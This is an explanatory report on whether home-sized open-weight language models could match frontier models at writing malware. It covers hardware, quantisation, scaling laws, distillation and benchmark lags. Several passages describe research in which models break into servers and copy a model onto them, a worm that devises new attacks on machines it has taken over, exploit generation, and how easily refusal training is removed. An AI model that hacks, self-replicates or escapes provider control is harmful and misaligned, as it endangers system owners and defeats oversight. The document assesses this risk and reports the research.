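# Whether AI models small enough for a home computer could match frontier models at writing malware

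## What it would mean for a local model to match a frontier model at malware

Malware is software written to harm a computer's users or take something from them. Large language models, the AI systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write most ordinary kinds of software, and malware uses the same languages and techniques. The most capable models run only in data centres, under the control of the companies that built them. Other models are free to download, and some are small enough to run on a well-equipped home computer. Whether these small models could match the best ones at writing malware depends partly on how their abilities are measured, and a good deal on how one defines "malware" and "match".

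### Open-weight, closed and local models

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. Training sets those values. The trained model takes in text and produces a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Anyone who has the file of parameters has the model, and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), classifies models by who has access to that file. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters private and lets users reach the model only through an interface it controls. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. In AISI's tests of hacking ability, which go back to 2023, the top performers have consistently been closed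 models.

A local model is an open-weight model of roughly 10 to 100 billion parameters that can run on one consumer machine. Qwen3.6-27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, qualifies with about 27 billion. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is far too large at about 753 billion by the count of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks AI hardware. So is DeepSeek V4-Pro, which the chip maker NVIDIA lists at 1.6 trillion. Most headlines about open models catching up at hacking are based on these two larger models, so they usually don't apply to home computers.

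Two techniques complicate the relationship between a model's size and the hardware it needs. One is the mixture of experts, a design that splits much of the model into many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from August 2025, has 128 experts in each layer and uses four of them per token, so only 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters are active at a time, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss*. This saves computation but doesn't save memory in the same way, because the next token may need different experts and the machine has to keep all of them available. GLM-5.2 has about 40 billion active parameters, few enough to suggest a local model, but a machine running it also has to store the other 700 billion.

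The second technique, quantisation, does save memory, by storing each parameter less precisely in fewer bits. Sixteen bits per parameter is a common starting point. The experts in gpt-oss-120b hold more than 90% of its parameters, and SemiAnalysis gives their storage as 4.25 bits each, which lets the model fit on a single 80 GB card. The loss in quality can be small. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran the model at eight bits instead of sixteen and reproduced the developer's scores on two science and mathematics benchmarks. That result is only weak evidence about the heavier compression that home users usually need.

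A model by itself only produces text. To act on a computer, it needs a harness, which is software that gives it tools, memory and instructions, runs the commands it writes and feeds back the results. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) argue that small models did badly in earlier security tests mainly because they knew too little, and that their ability to make decisions was already adequate. A harness that supplied the missing knowledge made up for the gap "to a surprising degree". This explanation is a hypothesis, but even if it is wrong, a hacking test measures a model and its harness together, so a weak score with a plain harness does not show the most the model can do.

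### What disappears when the weights are public

The developer of a closed model controls access to it, and so can monitor requests, screen them with classifiers (separate programs that flag dangerous content), ban accounts, fix failed safeguards and, as a last resort, withdraw the model. AISI points out that developers permanently lose these options once the weights are public, because copies can circulate and run on private systems that outsiders can't see.

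Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and this safeguard remains in a downloaded model because it is part of the weights. However, anyone who has the weights can often undo the training with little effort. Even intact, it may miss harmful requests that are not overtly malicious. CAISI gave 30 requests with a plainly stated malicious purpose to GLM-5.2, which refused most of them. The same model refused none of ten tasks that required it to build working exploits but were not framed as overtly malicious.

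People want open-weight models for the same features that make them hard to police. A hospital or law firm can run one without sending data to anyone else, and no supplier can change or withdraw it.

Very little of this depends on the computer being at home. Someone who installs an open-weight model on a rented server has already escaped the developer's monitoring. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of renting one suitable data-centre card at $1 to $2 an hour. Using a home machine also removes the last outside party, the company that owns the hardware, takes the payment and could close the account. Small size also matters for malware that carries a model with it, because a smaller model can run on more of the machines the malware reaches. So there is a real case for worrying about home-sized models in particular, but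 it is narrower than the case for worrying about open-weight models in general.

### Malware and the jobs behind it

A typical official definition of malware in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology covers software or firmware intended to run an unauthorised process that harms a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Its examples include viruses, which attach themselves to other programs; worms, which spread from machine to machine; Trojan horses, which pose as something useful; and spyware. *What is Malware?*, an essay by a practitioner, criticises this as wordy and proposes "code that is used to perform malicious actions". The shorter definition makes it plain that whether a program is malware depends on what somebody does with it. A tool that encrypts files can be used for backups or extortion, and a model asked to write one may be unable to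 tell which use is intended.

Writing the code is also only one of several jobs in an attack. Someone usually has to find a flaw in the victim's software, then build an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to gain access or control. The code has to get past security products and the people who monitor them. A person or program also has to run the attack, which means getting in, seeing what is there, moving on to other machines and changing course when a step fails.

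Skill at one of these jobs does not guarantee skill at the others. CAISI compared GLM-5.2, an open model running on data-centre GPUs, with Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model from Anthropic. GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of a set of difficult hacking puzzles, and Mythos Preview solved 65.6%. On an exploit-building benchmark, which supplies known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and scores how much control the exploit gains, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 and Mythos Preview 57.2. GLM-5.2's score was therefore about 60% of Mythos Preview's on the puzzles but only about 37% on the exploits. AISI found a smaller difference between types of task. GLM-5.2 performed like Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow security tasks but only like the older Opus 4.5 in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack.

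A model can also be weak at building exploits overall and still produce a worrying result in a specific case. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by a research group that tracks AI progress, includes an October 2026 report that GLM-5.3, which is the successor to GLM-5.2 and just as large, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the updates. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, so the model had to build the exploits but didn't have to discover the flaws.

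Evidence is thinnest on avoiding detection. AISI's ranges have no active defenders. Guan and colleagues installed no defensive software on their test network and deliberately left concealment out of their worm, and Air and colleagues attacked targets with no defensive layers. A high score in any of these settings does not show how long the same attack would last against a company that was watching for attacks.

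### Three tiers of malware

Because the difficulty varies so much, a single yes or no about "malware" would mislead. Three tiers make the question answerable:

1. Scripts and variants of known types. A simple program that records keystrokes belongs here, as does a reworked copy of something that already circulates. Public examples are plentiful, and an author whose program fails can simply try again.
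2. Tailored tools that work reliably against a given target. The target has its own software versions, settings and security products, most of which the author cannot inspect, and a failed attempt may raise the alarm.
3. Malware that carries new exploits, or that chooses its own actions during an attack.

The WannaCry worm of 2017 contrasts with the third tier because it spread using a fixed set of methods chosen in advance. It encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. A patch for the flaw it exploited had existed for months, and patched machines were safe from that route. Guan and colleagues built a laboratory worm that uses an open-weight model, running on machines the worm has already taken over, to devise a separate approach for each new target. Fixing one flaw therefore stops one approach but leaves the others open. Because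 the model runs on those compromised machines, no provider can cut off the worm's access to it.

That worm belongs in the third tier because it chooses its own actions. The researchers had planted known types of weakness on every machine, and the worm discovered no new kind. It also wasn't reliable in the second tier's sense. The researchers call an individual agent's execution of exploits "fundamentally fragile", and much of the worm's spread came from persistent retrying. The tiers therefore rank malware by what a defender would face, and are only a rough guide to how hard each kind is to make. A local model could reach part of the third tier while still failing at much of the second.

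### Two meanings of "match"

People who say small models will match frontier models may mean one of two things. In a fixed-level match, a local model reaches the level frontier models had at a stated date. In a same-date match, a local model equals the best frontier model available at the same time.

Air and colleagues tested whether AI models could break into a deliberately vulnerable web server and install a working copy of a language model on it. Qwen3.6-27B, running on one 80 GB data-centre card, succeeded in 33% of its attempts. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 6%, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, in none. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 81%. On this task, then, a model of home-computer size achieved a fixed-level match by passing the frontier of mid-2025, but it did not achieve a same-date match.

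Qwen3.6-27B tied with GPT-5.4, a closed model from March 2026, and would appear to match the closed models of its time if Opus 4.6 were left out of the comparison. The test conditions also differed. The closed models could not copy their own weights, so they installed those of a larger Qwen model, which meant moving a bigger file than Qwen3.6-27B did. They also used a different harness. The percentages exclude every run in which a model refused. If refusals count as failures, Qwen3.6-27B drops to 27% and GPT-5.4 falls further, to 15%, because it refused more than half the time. A local model can therefore be more useful to an attacker than an equally skilled closed model that refuses more often.

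Which meaning of "match" matters depends on the concern. If a certain level of skill is enough to cause serious damage, the important date is when local models reach that level, even if the frontier has moved far ahead by then. Comparing local and frontier models at the same date matters for the contest between attackers and defenders. AISI describes the delay between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses first.

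A claim that a local model matches a fixed level of frontier ability should also give the date of that level. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded, so "the frontier of early 2026" could mean two very different standards depending on the month. AISI warns that the lag it measured for open models does not predict whether they will repeat those jumps.

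### Why one GPU is not the same as one home computer

Language models run mostly on graphics processors, or GPUs, and run fastest when their parameters fit in the GPU's own memory. Research papers often stress that a model needs only a single GPU. For Guan and colleagues, that GPU is an A100 with 80 GB of memory, which they describe as common in cloud services, research clusters and corporate networks. NVIDIA, the manufacturer, calls an 80 GB card of this class a "data center GPU". Its top gaming card, the RTX 5090, has 32 GB, and Epoch AI put its price at under $2,500 in August 2025. OpenAI makes a similar distinction between its two open-weight models. In its public description of *gpt-oss-120b*, the larger one, it says that model is for production use on an 80 GB card and recommends the smaller one, which has 21 billion parameters, for local use.

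| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Hardware in tests, or the developer's recommendation | Fits a 32 GB gaming card? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | Cloud servers | No |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | about 40 billion | Data-centre GPUs | No |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122 billion | 10 billion | Two 80 GB cards | No |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | One 80 GB card | No |
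| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | One 80 GB card | Yes, with quantisation |
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 billion | 3.6 billion | Local machines | Yes |

A single-GPU result may still carry over to a home computer. Air and colleagues ran Qwen3.6-27B on an A100, a data-centre GPU, but they note that it falls below the 40 billion parameters that Epoch AI treats as the limit for an RTX 5090. The model would fit on that gaming card in compressed form. Air and colleagues did not run it there, so their experiment doesn't show whether it would still score 33% when compressed and run on slower hardware.

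## What limits a model that must fit in a home computer

A simple memory calculation shows which models fit in a home computer, and a similar one gives their maximum speed. It is harder to work out how capable these models can be, because that depends on how developers train them and how much a given number of parameters can hold.

### Fitting the model into memory

A model's size in bytes is its number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. At 16 bits, Qwen3.6-27B takes 54 GB, far more than the 32 GB of memory on an RTX 5090. At eight bits it takes 27 GB, and at four bits 13.5 GB. Home users often use four bits, at which 32 billion parameters need 16 GB, 70 billion need 35 GB and 100 billion need 50 GB. Four-bit files are a little larger than this because they also store a scaling factor for each small group of parameters. This is why the experts in gpt-oss-120b take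 4.25 bits per parameter.

The model also needs memory for its context, the text it is currently taking into account. It keeps intermediate results for each token of the context in a cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute them every time it produces a new token. A conventional model with 32 billion parameters might have 64 layers, each storing two sets of eight vectors per token, with 128 two-byte numbers in each vector. Its cache then grows by 2 × 64 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes per token, or about 0.26 MB. A 32 GB card that already holds 16 GB of parameters has room for about 60,000 tokens at most, and an agent exploring a large program or network can fill that quickly. Many newer designs store less per token. A harness can also summarise older material to save space, but the summary may leave out a detail that matters later.

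### Home hardware at late-2026 prices

A gaming card has its own fast memory, separate from the rest of the computer's. In some newer desktops, the main processor and the GPU share a single pool of memory, which can be much larger. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA RTX Spark Compact Desktops Out Now* (2026) carries NVIDIA's announcement of Windows machines of this kind with up to 128 GB, which NVIDIA advertises as able to run 120-billion-parameter models. A user of gpt-oss-120b therefore no longer needs a data-centre card.

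This hardware is expensive, and prices rose steeply during 2026. The RTX 5090 once sold for under $2,000. By 15 November the cheapest at a large American retailer cost $6,599, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*. The DGX Spark, a small NVIDIA desktop with 128 GB of memory, went from $3,999 at launch to $6,995 in October. A new version with half the memory costs $4,999, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA DGX Spark 64 GB Reduces Memory to Stem RAM Price Increases* (2026). A workstation card with 96 GB cost $13,250 in mid-2026, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Price Jumps to $13,250*.

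Apple (2026) sells the Mac Studio desktop with up to 128 GB of shared memory on its M5 Max chip and up to 512 GB on the M5 Ultra. Cult of Mac's *Mac Studio upgraded with super-fast M5 Max and M5 Ultra processors* gives the advertised starting price as $2,499, which is for an M5 Max with only 36 GB, according to Stout's *Mac Studio M5 Max, M5 Ultra*. The 512 GB version starts at $22,299, according to TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*.

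| Machine | Memory | Price in 2026 | Price per GB | Largest model at four bits, with a quarter of the memory left free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 (card only) | 32 GB | $6,599 | $206 | 48 billion parameters |
| DGX Spark, smaller version | 64 GB | $4,999 | $78 | 96 billion |
| RTX PRO 6000 (card only) | 96 GB | $13,250 | $138 | 144 billion |
| DGX Spark | 128 GB | $6,995 | $55 | 192 billion |
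| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | 512 GB | $22,299 | $44 | 768 billion |

The last row makes it harder to say what counts as a home-sized model. GLM-5.2 takes about 377 GB at four bits, so it fits on a single Mac Studio, and it is the kind of model behind most headlines about open-weight hacking. The only obstacle is the computer's $22,299 price, which few households will pay but a criminal group could.

Hardware prices usually fall, but they rose in 2026, so forecasts that relied on falling prices to predict the spread of local models would have been wrong for that year. *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (Schiesser, 2026) reports that graphics card prices rose 35% in three months. TechRadar calculates that Apple's upgrade to 512 GB costs about 3.9 times as much per gigabyte as the same step did in 2025.

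### How fast it can write

A computer has to read every active parameter from memory to produce one token. With a single user, this reading usually takes longer than the calculations, so the memory's bandwidth (the data it delivers per second) limits the speed. The maximum number of tokens per second is the bandwidth divided by the bytes read per token.

NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* lists 32 GB of memory with a 512-bit connection, which delivers about 1,790 GB per second. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, so the computer has to read 16 GB per token for a model with 32 billion parameters at four bits. This limits the speed to about 110 tokens per second, much faster than anyone can read. Real speeds are lower, partly because the computer also has to read the cache. If the cache had grown to 16 GB too, the limit would drop by half.

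Machines with shared memory have more space for a model than the gaming card but less bandwidth. The M5 Max delivers 614 GB per second according to Apple, about a third of the card's rate. A large dense model would be slow on it, but a mixture of experts would run faster because it reads only its active parameters for each token.

| Model at about four bits | Read per token | Limit on an RTX 5090 | Limit on an M5 Max with 128 GB |
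|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 32 billion | 16 GB | 112 tokens a second | 38 |
| Dense, 70 billion | 35 GB | Does not fit | 18 |
| Dense, 120 billion | 60 GB | Does not fit | 10 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, 10 billion active | 5 GB | Does not fit | 123 |
| gpt-oss-120b, 5.1 billion active | 2.7 GB | Does not fit | 227 |

These speeds are upper bounds, and the one for gpt-oss-120b is especially loose because the parameters outside its experts take more than 4.25 bits each. Even so, a mixture of experts is more than ten times as fast as a dense model of the same total size. The same calculation for GLM-5.2, which has 40 billion active parameters, gives an upper bound of 60 tokens a second on an M5 Ultra with 1,200 GB per second of memory bandwidth.

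An agent uses far more tokens than a person chatting does, but most of them are input. At each step, the harness sends the model the history so far, including its earlier commands and their results, and all of this counts towards the total again. In an attack that takes 2,000 steps, with an average history of 50,000 tokens, the model reads 100 million tokens. If it writes 500 tokens at each step, it writes only a million, which takes 2.8 hours on a machine that generates 100 tokens a second. Writing 100 million tokens on the same machine would take 11.6 days.

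Reading input is faster than writing output because the computer has the whole input in advance. It can process many tokens together, so it loads the parameters once for all of them, and the chip's calculating speed, rather than memory bandwidth, becomes the main limit. Apple says the M5 Ultra has 50% more bandwidth than its predecessor but reads input up to four times as fast. Software can also keep the cache from the previous step and process only the new text.

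The saving is smaller for models that reason at length before they act. If the same agent wrote 5,000 tokens per step, generating the text would take 28 hours. Home hardware would therefore slow attackers down, which matters when defenders respond within minutes, but it would seldom prevent them from completing a task.

### What more training data can do

Scaling laws are formulas that predict how well a model will do from its size and the amount of text it learns from. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the best known of them for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), using over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a later attempt to replicate the result, writes the formula as:

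L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are penalties, one for too few parameters and one for too little data. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from the training runs.

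Training a model takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A developer with a fixed amount of computation therefore has to choose between a larger model and more data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow in proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model of 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only about 300 billion tokens. *EfficientLLM* (2025) notes that both models used the same computation. Gopher did worse because its developers trained it on too little data for its size.

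The Chinchilla ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute. It doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards, which matters a great deal for a model meant for home computers. Developers therefore train small models on far more data, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls deliberate overtraining. Epoch AI found that recent open-weight models use about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio, counting active parameters. For a dense model of 30 billion parameters, that would raise the training data from 600 billion tokens to 12 trillion.

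More data shrinks the third term of the formula, the data penalty, but not the second, the size penalty A/N^α. If β is one third, close to the published estimates, 20 times the data cuts the data penalty by 63%. Cutting it by the same proportion again would take another twentyfold increase, to 240 trillion tokens. If α is also about one third, the size penalty is 3.2 times as large at 30 billion parameters as at 1 trillion, no matter how much data is used. A small model can therefore outperform a large one that was trained on too little data, as Chinchilla did, but under this formula it can't match a large one trained equally well on the same data.

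The formula is a limited guide to how well a model writes malware. It predicts loss averaged over all kinds of text, and a small difference in loss may mean a large difference in skill at exploits, or none. Its predictions also become less reliable further from the data it was fitted to, as *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found when it extrapolated the Chinchilla formula to more computation. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on 12 trillion tokens takes roughly 45 times the computation of the largest run that could have been in the original data. The formula's constants also apply to only one training recipe. Better data and methods change them, and the resulting yearly gains in efficiency let small models outperform much larger ones from earlier years.

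### How much a small model can know

One advantage of a larger model is that it can store more facts. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) wanted to measure how many facts a model holds. Nobody can count the facts in ordinary training text, so they generated biographies of up to 20 million imaginary people, with details such as a birth date, university and employer, and trained models only on those. They had chosen the details at random, so they could calculate how much information there was to learn. For example, a birth city chosen from 200 possibilities contains about 7.6 bits of information.

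In one study, language models stored about two bits of knowledge per parameter across a range of sizes and designs. At that rate, a 30-billion-parameter model can hold 60 billion bits (7.5 GB), and a 1-trillion-parameter model can hold 2 trillion bits (250 GB). *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter, which would raise both totals but keep the larger one 33 times the smaller.

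A model stores two bits of knowledge per parameter if it encounters each fact about 1,000 times in training, and one bit if it encounters each fact 100 times. Models stored much less of the useful knowledge when the training data also contained seven times as much junk text, but marking the text that came from good sources recovered most of that loss. This suggests that a small model will store information about well-known security flaws and common programming interfaces, and will be weakest on the details of obscure products.

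A mixture-of-experts model can store most of the facts that a dense model of the same total size can. In Allen-Zhu and Li's tests, dense models stored only 1.3 times as much as models with 32 experts and the same total number of parameters, even though the models with experts used just 8.8% of their parameters for each token. If the same held for gpt-oss-120b, it could store about three times as many facts as a dense model with 30 billion parameters, while reading far less memory per token.

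It is unclear whether 60 billion bits is too little for writing malware. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, so a model of 30 billion parameters could in principle hold four times that much. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* also cites a much less favourable estimate, that memorising every fact in the Wikidata database would take about 1 trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. The estimates are based on different facts and different amounts of repetition, and neither measures the knowledge an attacker needs. A developer could also train a security model on a larger share of security text, and a harness can make up for some of the shortfall by supplying knowledge the model lacks.

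### What compression costs

Allen-Zhu and Li also compressed their trained models. At eight bits the models kept all their knowledge, in line with CAISI's check of GLM-5.2, but at four bits capacity fell from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7. For storing facts in a home computer's limited memory, a smaller, less compressed model would therefore be better. In 16 GB, 16 billion parameters at eight bits would hold 32 billion bits of knowledge, compared with about 22 billion for 32 billion parameters at four bits.

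This result is probably close to the worst case for four-bit compression. The test models were filled with random facts, so they had little spare capacity, and the researchers compressed them only after training. Developers can now prepare a model for compression during training. OpenAI did the later training of gpt-oss-120b in 2025 with its experts already at about four bits. Its published scores are for that form, so a home user who downloads the model loses nothing relative to those scores. For other models, the size of the loss depends on who compressed them and how.

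### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Ordinary training text gives only the word that came next. A teacher can supply its probability for every possible next word, so the student also learns which alternatives were nearly right. If the developer gives access only to the teacher's written answers, the student can still learn from those.

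*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) tested distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs, using models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. Students learned more efficiently from a teacher than from ordinary text, provided that the teacher already existed or had other uses and that the training run was not too long for the student's size. Given enough data or computation, ordinary training did just as well, so distillation in this study did not lower the loss a small model could eventually reach.

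Past a certain point, improving the teacher made the student worse, which researchers call the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues attribute it to a difference in learning ability between the two models, which makes a better teacher's predictions harder for the student to imitate. Some students outperformed their teachers, so a teacher's level is not a strict limit, but that is no reason to expect a student of 30 billion parameters to overtake a frontier model.

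These experiments measured how well models predict web text, and gains on reasoning tasks can be much larger. In Epoch AI's table of scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B scored 47% in September 2024. Four months later, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on answers from its much larger R1 model scored 62%. The smaller model had learned from R1 to write out long chains of reasoning before answering, and ordinary web text contains little reasoning of this kind.

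The ability to write malware may be harder to distil from a closed model, because the model refuses many of the relevant requests and its developer can ban accounts that make them in bulk. General programming skill is easier to distil, and much of writing malware is general programming.

### Reasoning for longer

Some of that 15-point gain probably came from the reasoning itself. A model that works through a problem in writing can try an approach, notice an error and start again, using more time instead of more parameters. This suits a home computer, because the user has already paid for the machine and can leave it running. At 110 tokens a second, 20,000 tokens of reasoning take about three minutes. On the M5 Max, where the same dense model is limited to 38 tokens a second, they take almost nine.

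By July 2025 EXAONE 4.0 32B, a reasoning model from LG, had scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's table, up from a best score of 47% for models of this size ten months earlier, with no increase in parameters. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which Epoch AI lists at 1.8 trillion parameters, scored 31%. Epoch AI warns that small models are more likely to have been tuned for particular benchmarks, so these scores may overstate the small models' ability.

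Longer reasoning suits exploit writing because the model can run its code and see whether it works. It helps less when the model lacks a fact. A model that has never learned how an obscure device responds to a certain message can't deduce the response by thinking longer, though it may be able to find out by testing the device if it has access.

### Why the frontier keeps its lead

The companies that build frontier models can use all these techniques too. They can train on more and better data, add reasoning, and distil from stronger models that they haven't released. If an improvement helps a model with 30 billion parameters, they can usually apply it to one with 1 trillion, and the larger model then keeps the advantage of its size. If this argument is right, a local model may eventually reach any fixed level of ability, but it will not match the best frontier model available at the same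 time.

Epoch AI's scores fit the argument. In September 2024, the small model Qwen2.5-32B scored 47%, when OpenAI's o1-mini had just scored 62%. The following July, another small model, EXAONE, reached 74%, when xAI's Grok 4 was at 87%. The small models had gained 27 points but narrowed the gap by only two. Two dates on one benchmark don't establish a trend, but they show that small models can improve quickly and still remain almost as far behind the frontier.

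The argument assumes that a method helps large models about as much as small ones. Distillation is a partial exception because the strongest model has no stronger model to learn from. It can narrow the gap, although a small model that learns from frontier models will normally stay behind them. A more serious weakness is the assumption that frontier developers want their models to be good at the task. They do want this for mathematics, but they train their models to refuse to write malware and may leave some of the relevant skills undeveloped. A small model built for attacks could therefore be more useful to an attacker than a stronger general model, but this would not show that it had matched what a frontier model could do without those restrictions.

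### Tasks with a ceiling

A lead in ability matters only where a task leaves room to do better. Once two models can both write a working keystroke recorder, the stronger one has little left to gain on that task. Suppose that a frontier model's odds of success are always seven times a local model's:

| Task | Local model succeeds | Frontier model succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98% | 99.7% |
| Moderate | 50% | 88% |
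| Hard | 12.5% | 50% |
| Very hard | 2% | 12.5% |

The difference in ability is the same in every row, but it barely affects the success rate on the easy task. Repeated attempts also narrow the gap in success rates on harder tasks. A local model that succeeds 12.5% of the time has a 93% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. Real attempts are less independent, because a model that gets a problem wrong tends to repeat the same mistake.

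For scripts and variants of known malware, the first of the three tiers, extra ability soon stops improving the result, and a model can retry any number of times. A small model could therefore match frontier models of the same date at this tier, even if they stay far ahead in general ability. Extra ability also stops helping with an exploit for a known flaw once the code reliably takes control of an unpatched machine, but the difficulty of getting that far varies enormously from one flaw to another.

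The standard for tailored tools, the second tier, can rise because security companies update their products in response to new malware. The attacker also can't count on 20 tries, since a failed attempt may alert defenders. Finding new flaws can get harder too, because defenders may use frontier models to find and fix the easier ones first. A local model that reaches the same level a year later would then find fewer of them left. It could still use the old flaws against any machine whose owner had not installed the fixes.

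## How far local models trail on general benchmarks

Researchers usually measure small models' lag behind frontier models in months. They take a small model's benchmark score and find the first frontier model that reached it. The lag is the time between the two models' releases. General benchmarks give a first estimate of when a local model can reach a fixed level of frontier ability, because they cover many more models than security tests do and much of writing malware is ordinary programming.

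### Counting the months

Epoch AI's scores on GPQA Diamond, the set of difficult science questions, are enough to work out the lag for several generations of local models:

| Local model | Released | Score | First frontier model at that level | Released | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | June 2024 | 36% | GPT-4 Preview (42%) | November 2023 | 7.6 months |
| Qwen2.5-32B | September 2024 | 47% | Claude 3 Opus (47%) | February 2024 | 6.6 months |
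| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | January 2025 | 62% | o1-mini (62%) | September 2024 | 4.3 months |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | July 2025 | 74% | o1 (75%) | December 2024 | 7.3 months |

The lag is the time local models take to reach a score that frontier models have already reached. It can change separately from the difference in scores on a single date. If frontier models start improving faster while the lag stays at seven months, the difference in ability grows.

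A lag calculated from one pair of models also depends on luck. Frontier scores rise in jumps, so a local model that falls just short of one jump can look months better than a model that just clears it.

### Models that fit on one gaming card

An August 2025 Epoch AI study of models for home use put their lag at 6 to 12 months. To smooth out jumps in the scores, Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the best scores of small open-weight models and another to the best scores of any model, then averaged the time between the points where the two lines reached the same score. A model counted as small if it fit in the memory of the best gaming card of its time at about four bits per parameter. That meant at most 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the RTX 5090.

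| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of several benchmarks | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Users' votes between two models' answers | 12.4 months |

The first three rows are not independent, because the Intelligence Index included both MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond at the time. The lag in real use may be somewhat longer because of the benchmark tuning that Epoch AI warned about. The LM Arena result fits that warning, since users there ask their own questions, so developers can't prepare for particular ones.

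LM Arena was also the benchmark where small models were catching up. Their best rating rose by 125 points a year, compared with 80 for frontier models. In August 2025 the best small model in the study was 79 points behind GPT-5, so at those rates small models would catch up in a little under two years. But these ratings measure which answers people prefer, and a model can write an answer people like without being able to complete a long technical task.

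Two of the study's assumptions matter for attacks run from home. Epoch AI took its scores from published tests and did not run the compressed models on a gaming card, so the lags probably leave out any loss from compression. It also allowed for only 8,000 tokens of context. Reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens of output, and Epoch AI estimates that the cache would then need about 15 GB instead of 6.6 GB. By the study's formula, the larger cache reduces the largest model an RTX 5090 can hold from about 40 billion parameters to about 25 billion. However, Epoch AI excluded mixture-of-experts models too big for a gaming card, and some of these now run on desktops with shared memory.

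### The best local models of 2026

More recent scores suggest a longer lag. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale. In the scores that Epoch AI published with its May 2026 analysis, Qwen 3.5 Flash, Alibaba's hosted version of a model with 35 billion parameters (3 billion active), has 144.9. It came out on 25 February 2026. OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April 2025, has 147.3. The local model was therefore at least ten months behind, and further behind if another frontier model passed 144.9 before o3. The same calculation puts gpt-oss-120b at least six months behind when it came out in August 2025.

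The ten-month figure is uncertain because Epoch AI's range for Qwen 3.5 Flash runs from 141.0 to 151.4. At the bottom of the range, the model would be weaker than o3-mini, released in January 2025, and the lag would be more than a year. At the top, it would beat GPT-5, released in August 2025, and the lag would be less than seven months.

A comparison between models from the same company is easier to interpret. In July 2025 Alibaba released an open-weight model with 235 billion parameters that scores 145.8 on the ECI. Seven months later it had a model with about a seventh as many parameters that scored nearly the same.

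Epoch AI had not scored Gemma 4 31B, the model of this size that Google DeepMind released in April 2026. Alibaba has since replaced Qwen3.6-27B, which Air and colleagues used in their self-replication experiment. It released Qwen3.8 27B in August and, on 4 December, the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B, a mixture of experts with 3 billion active parameters. The December model needs 18 GB of memory according to 凤凰网's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026), a Chinese news report, which is about what 35 billion parameters take at four bits each. However, Qwen's download page lists 57 billion parameters, which would take 28.5 GB at that precision and leave little of a 32 GB card for context.

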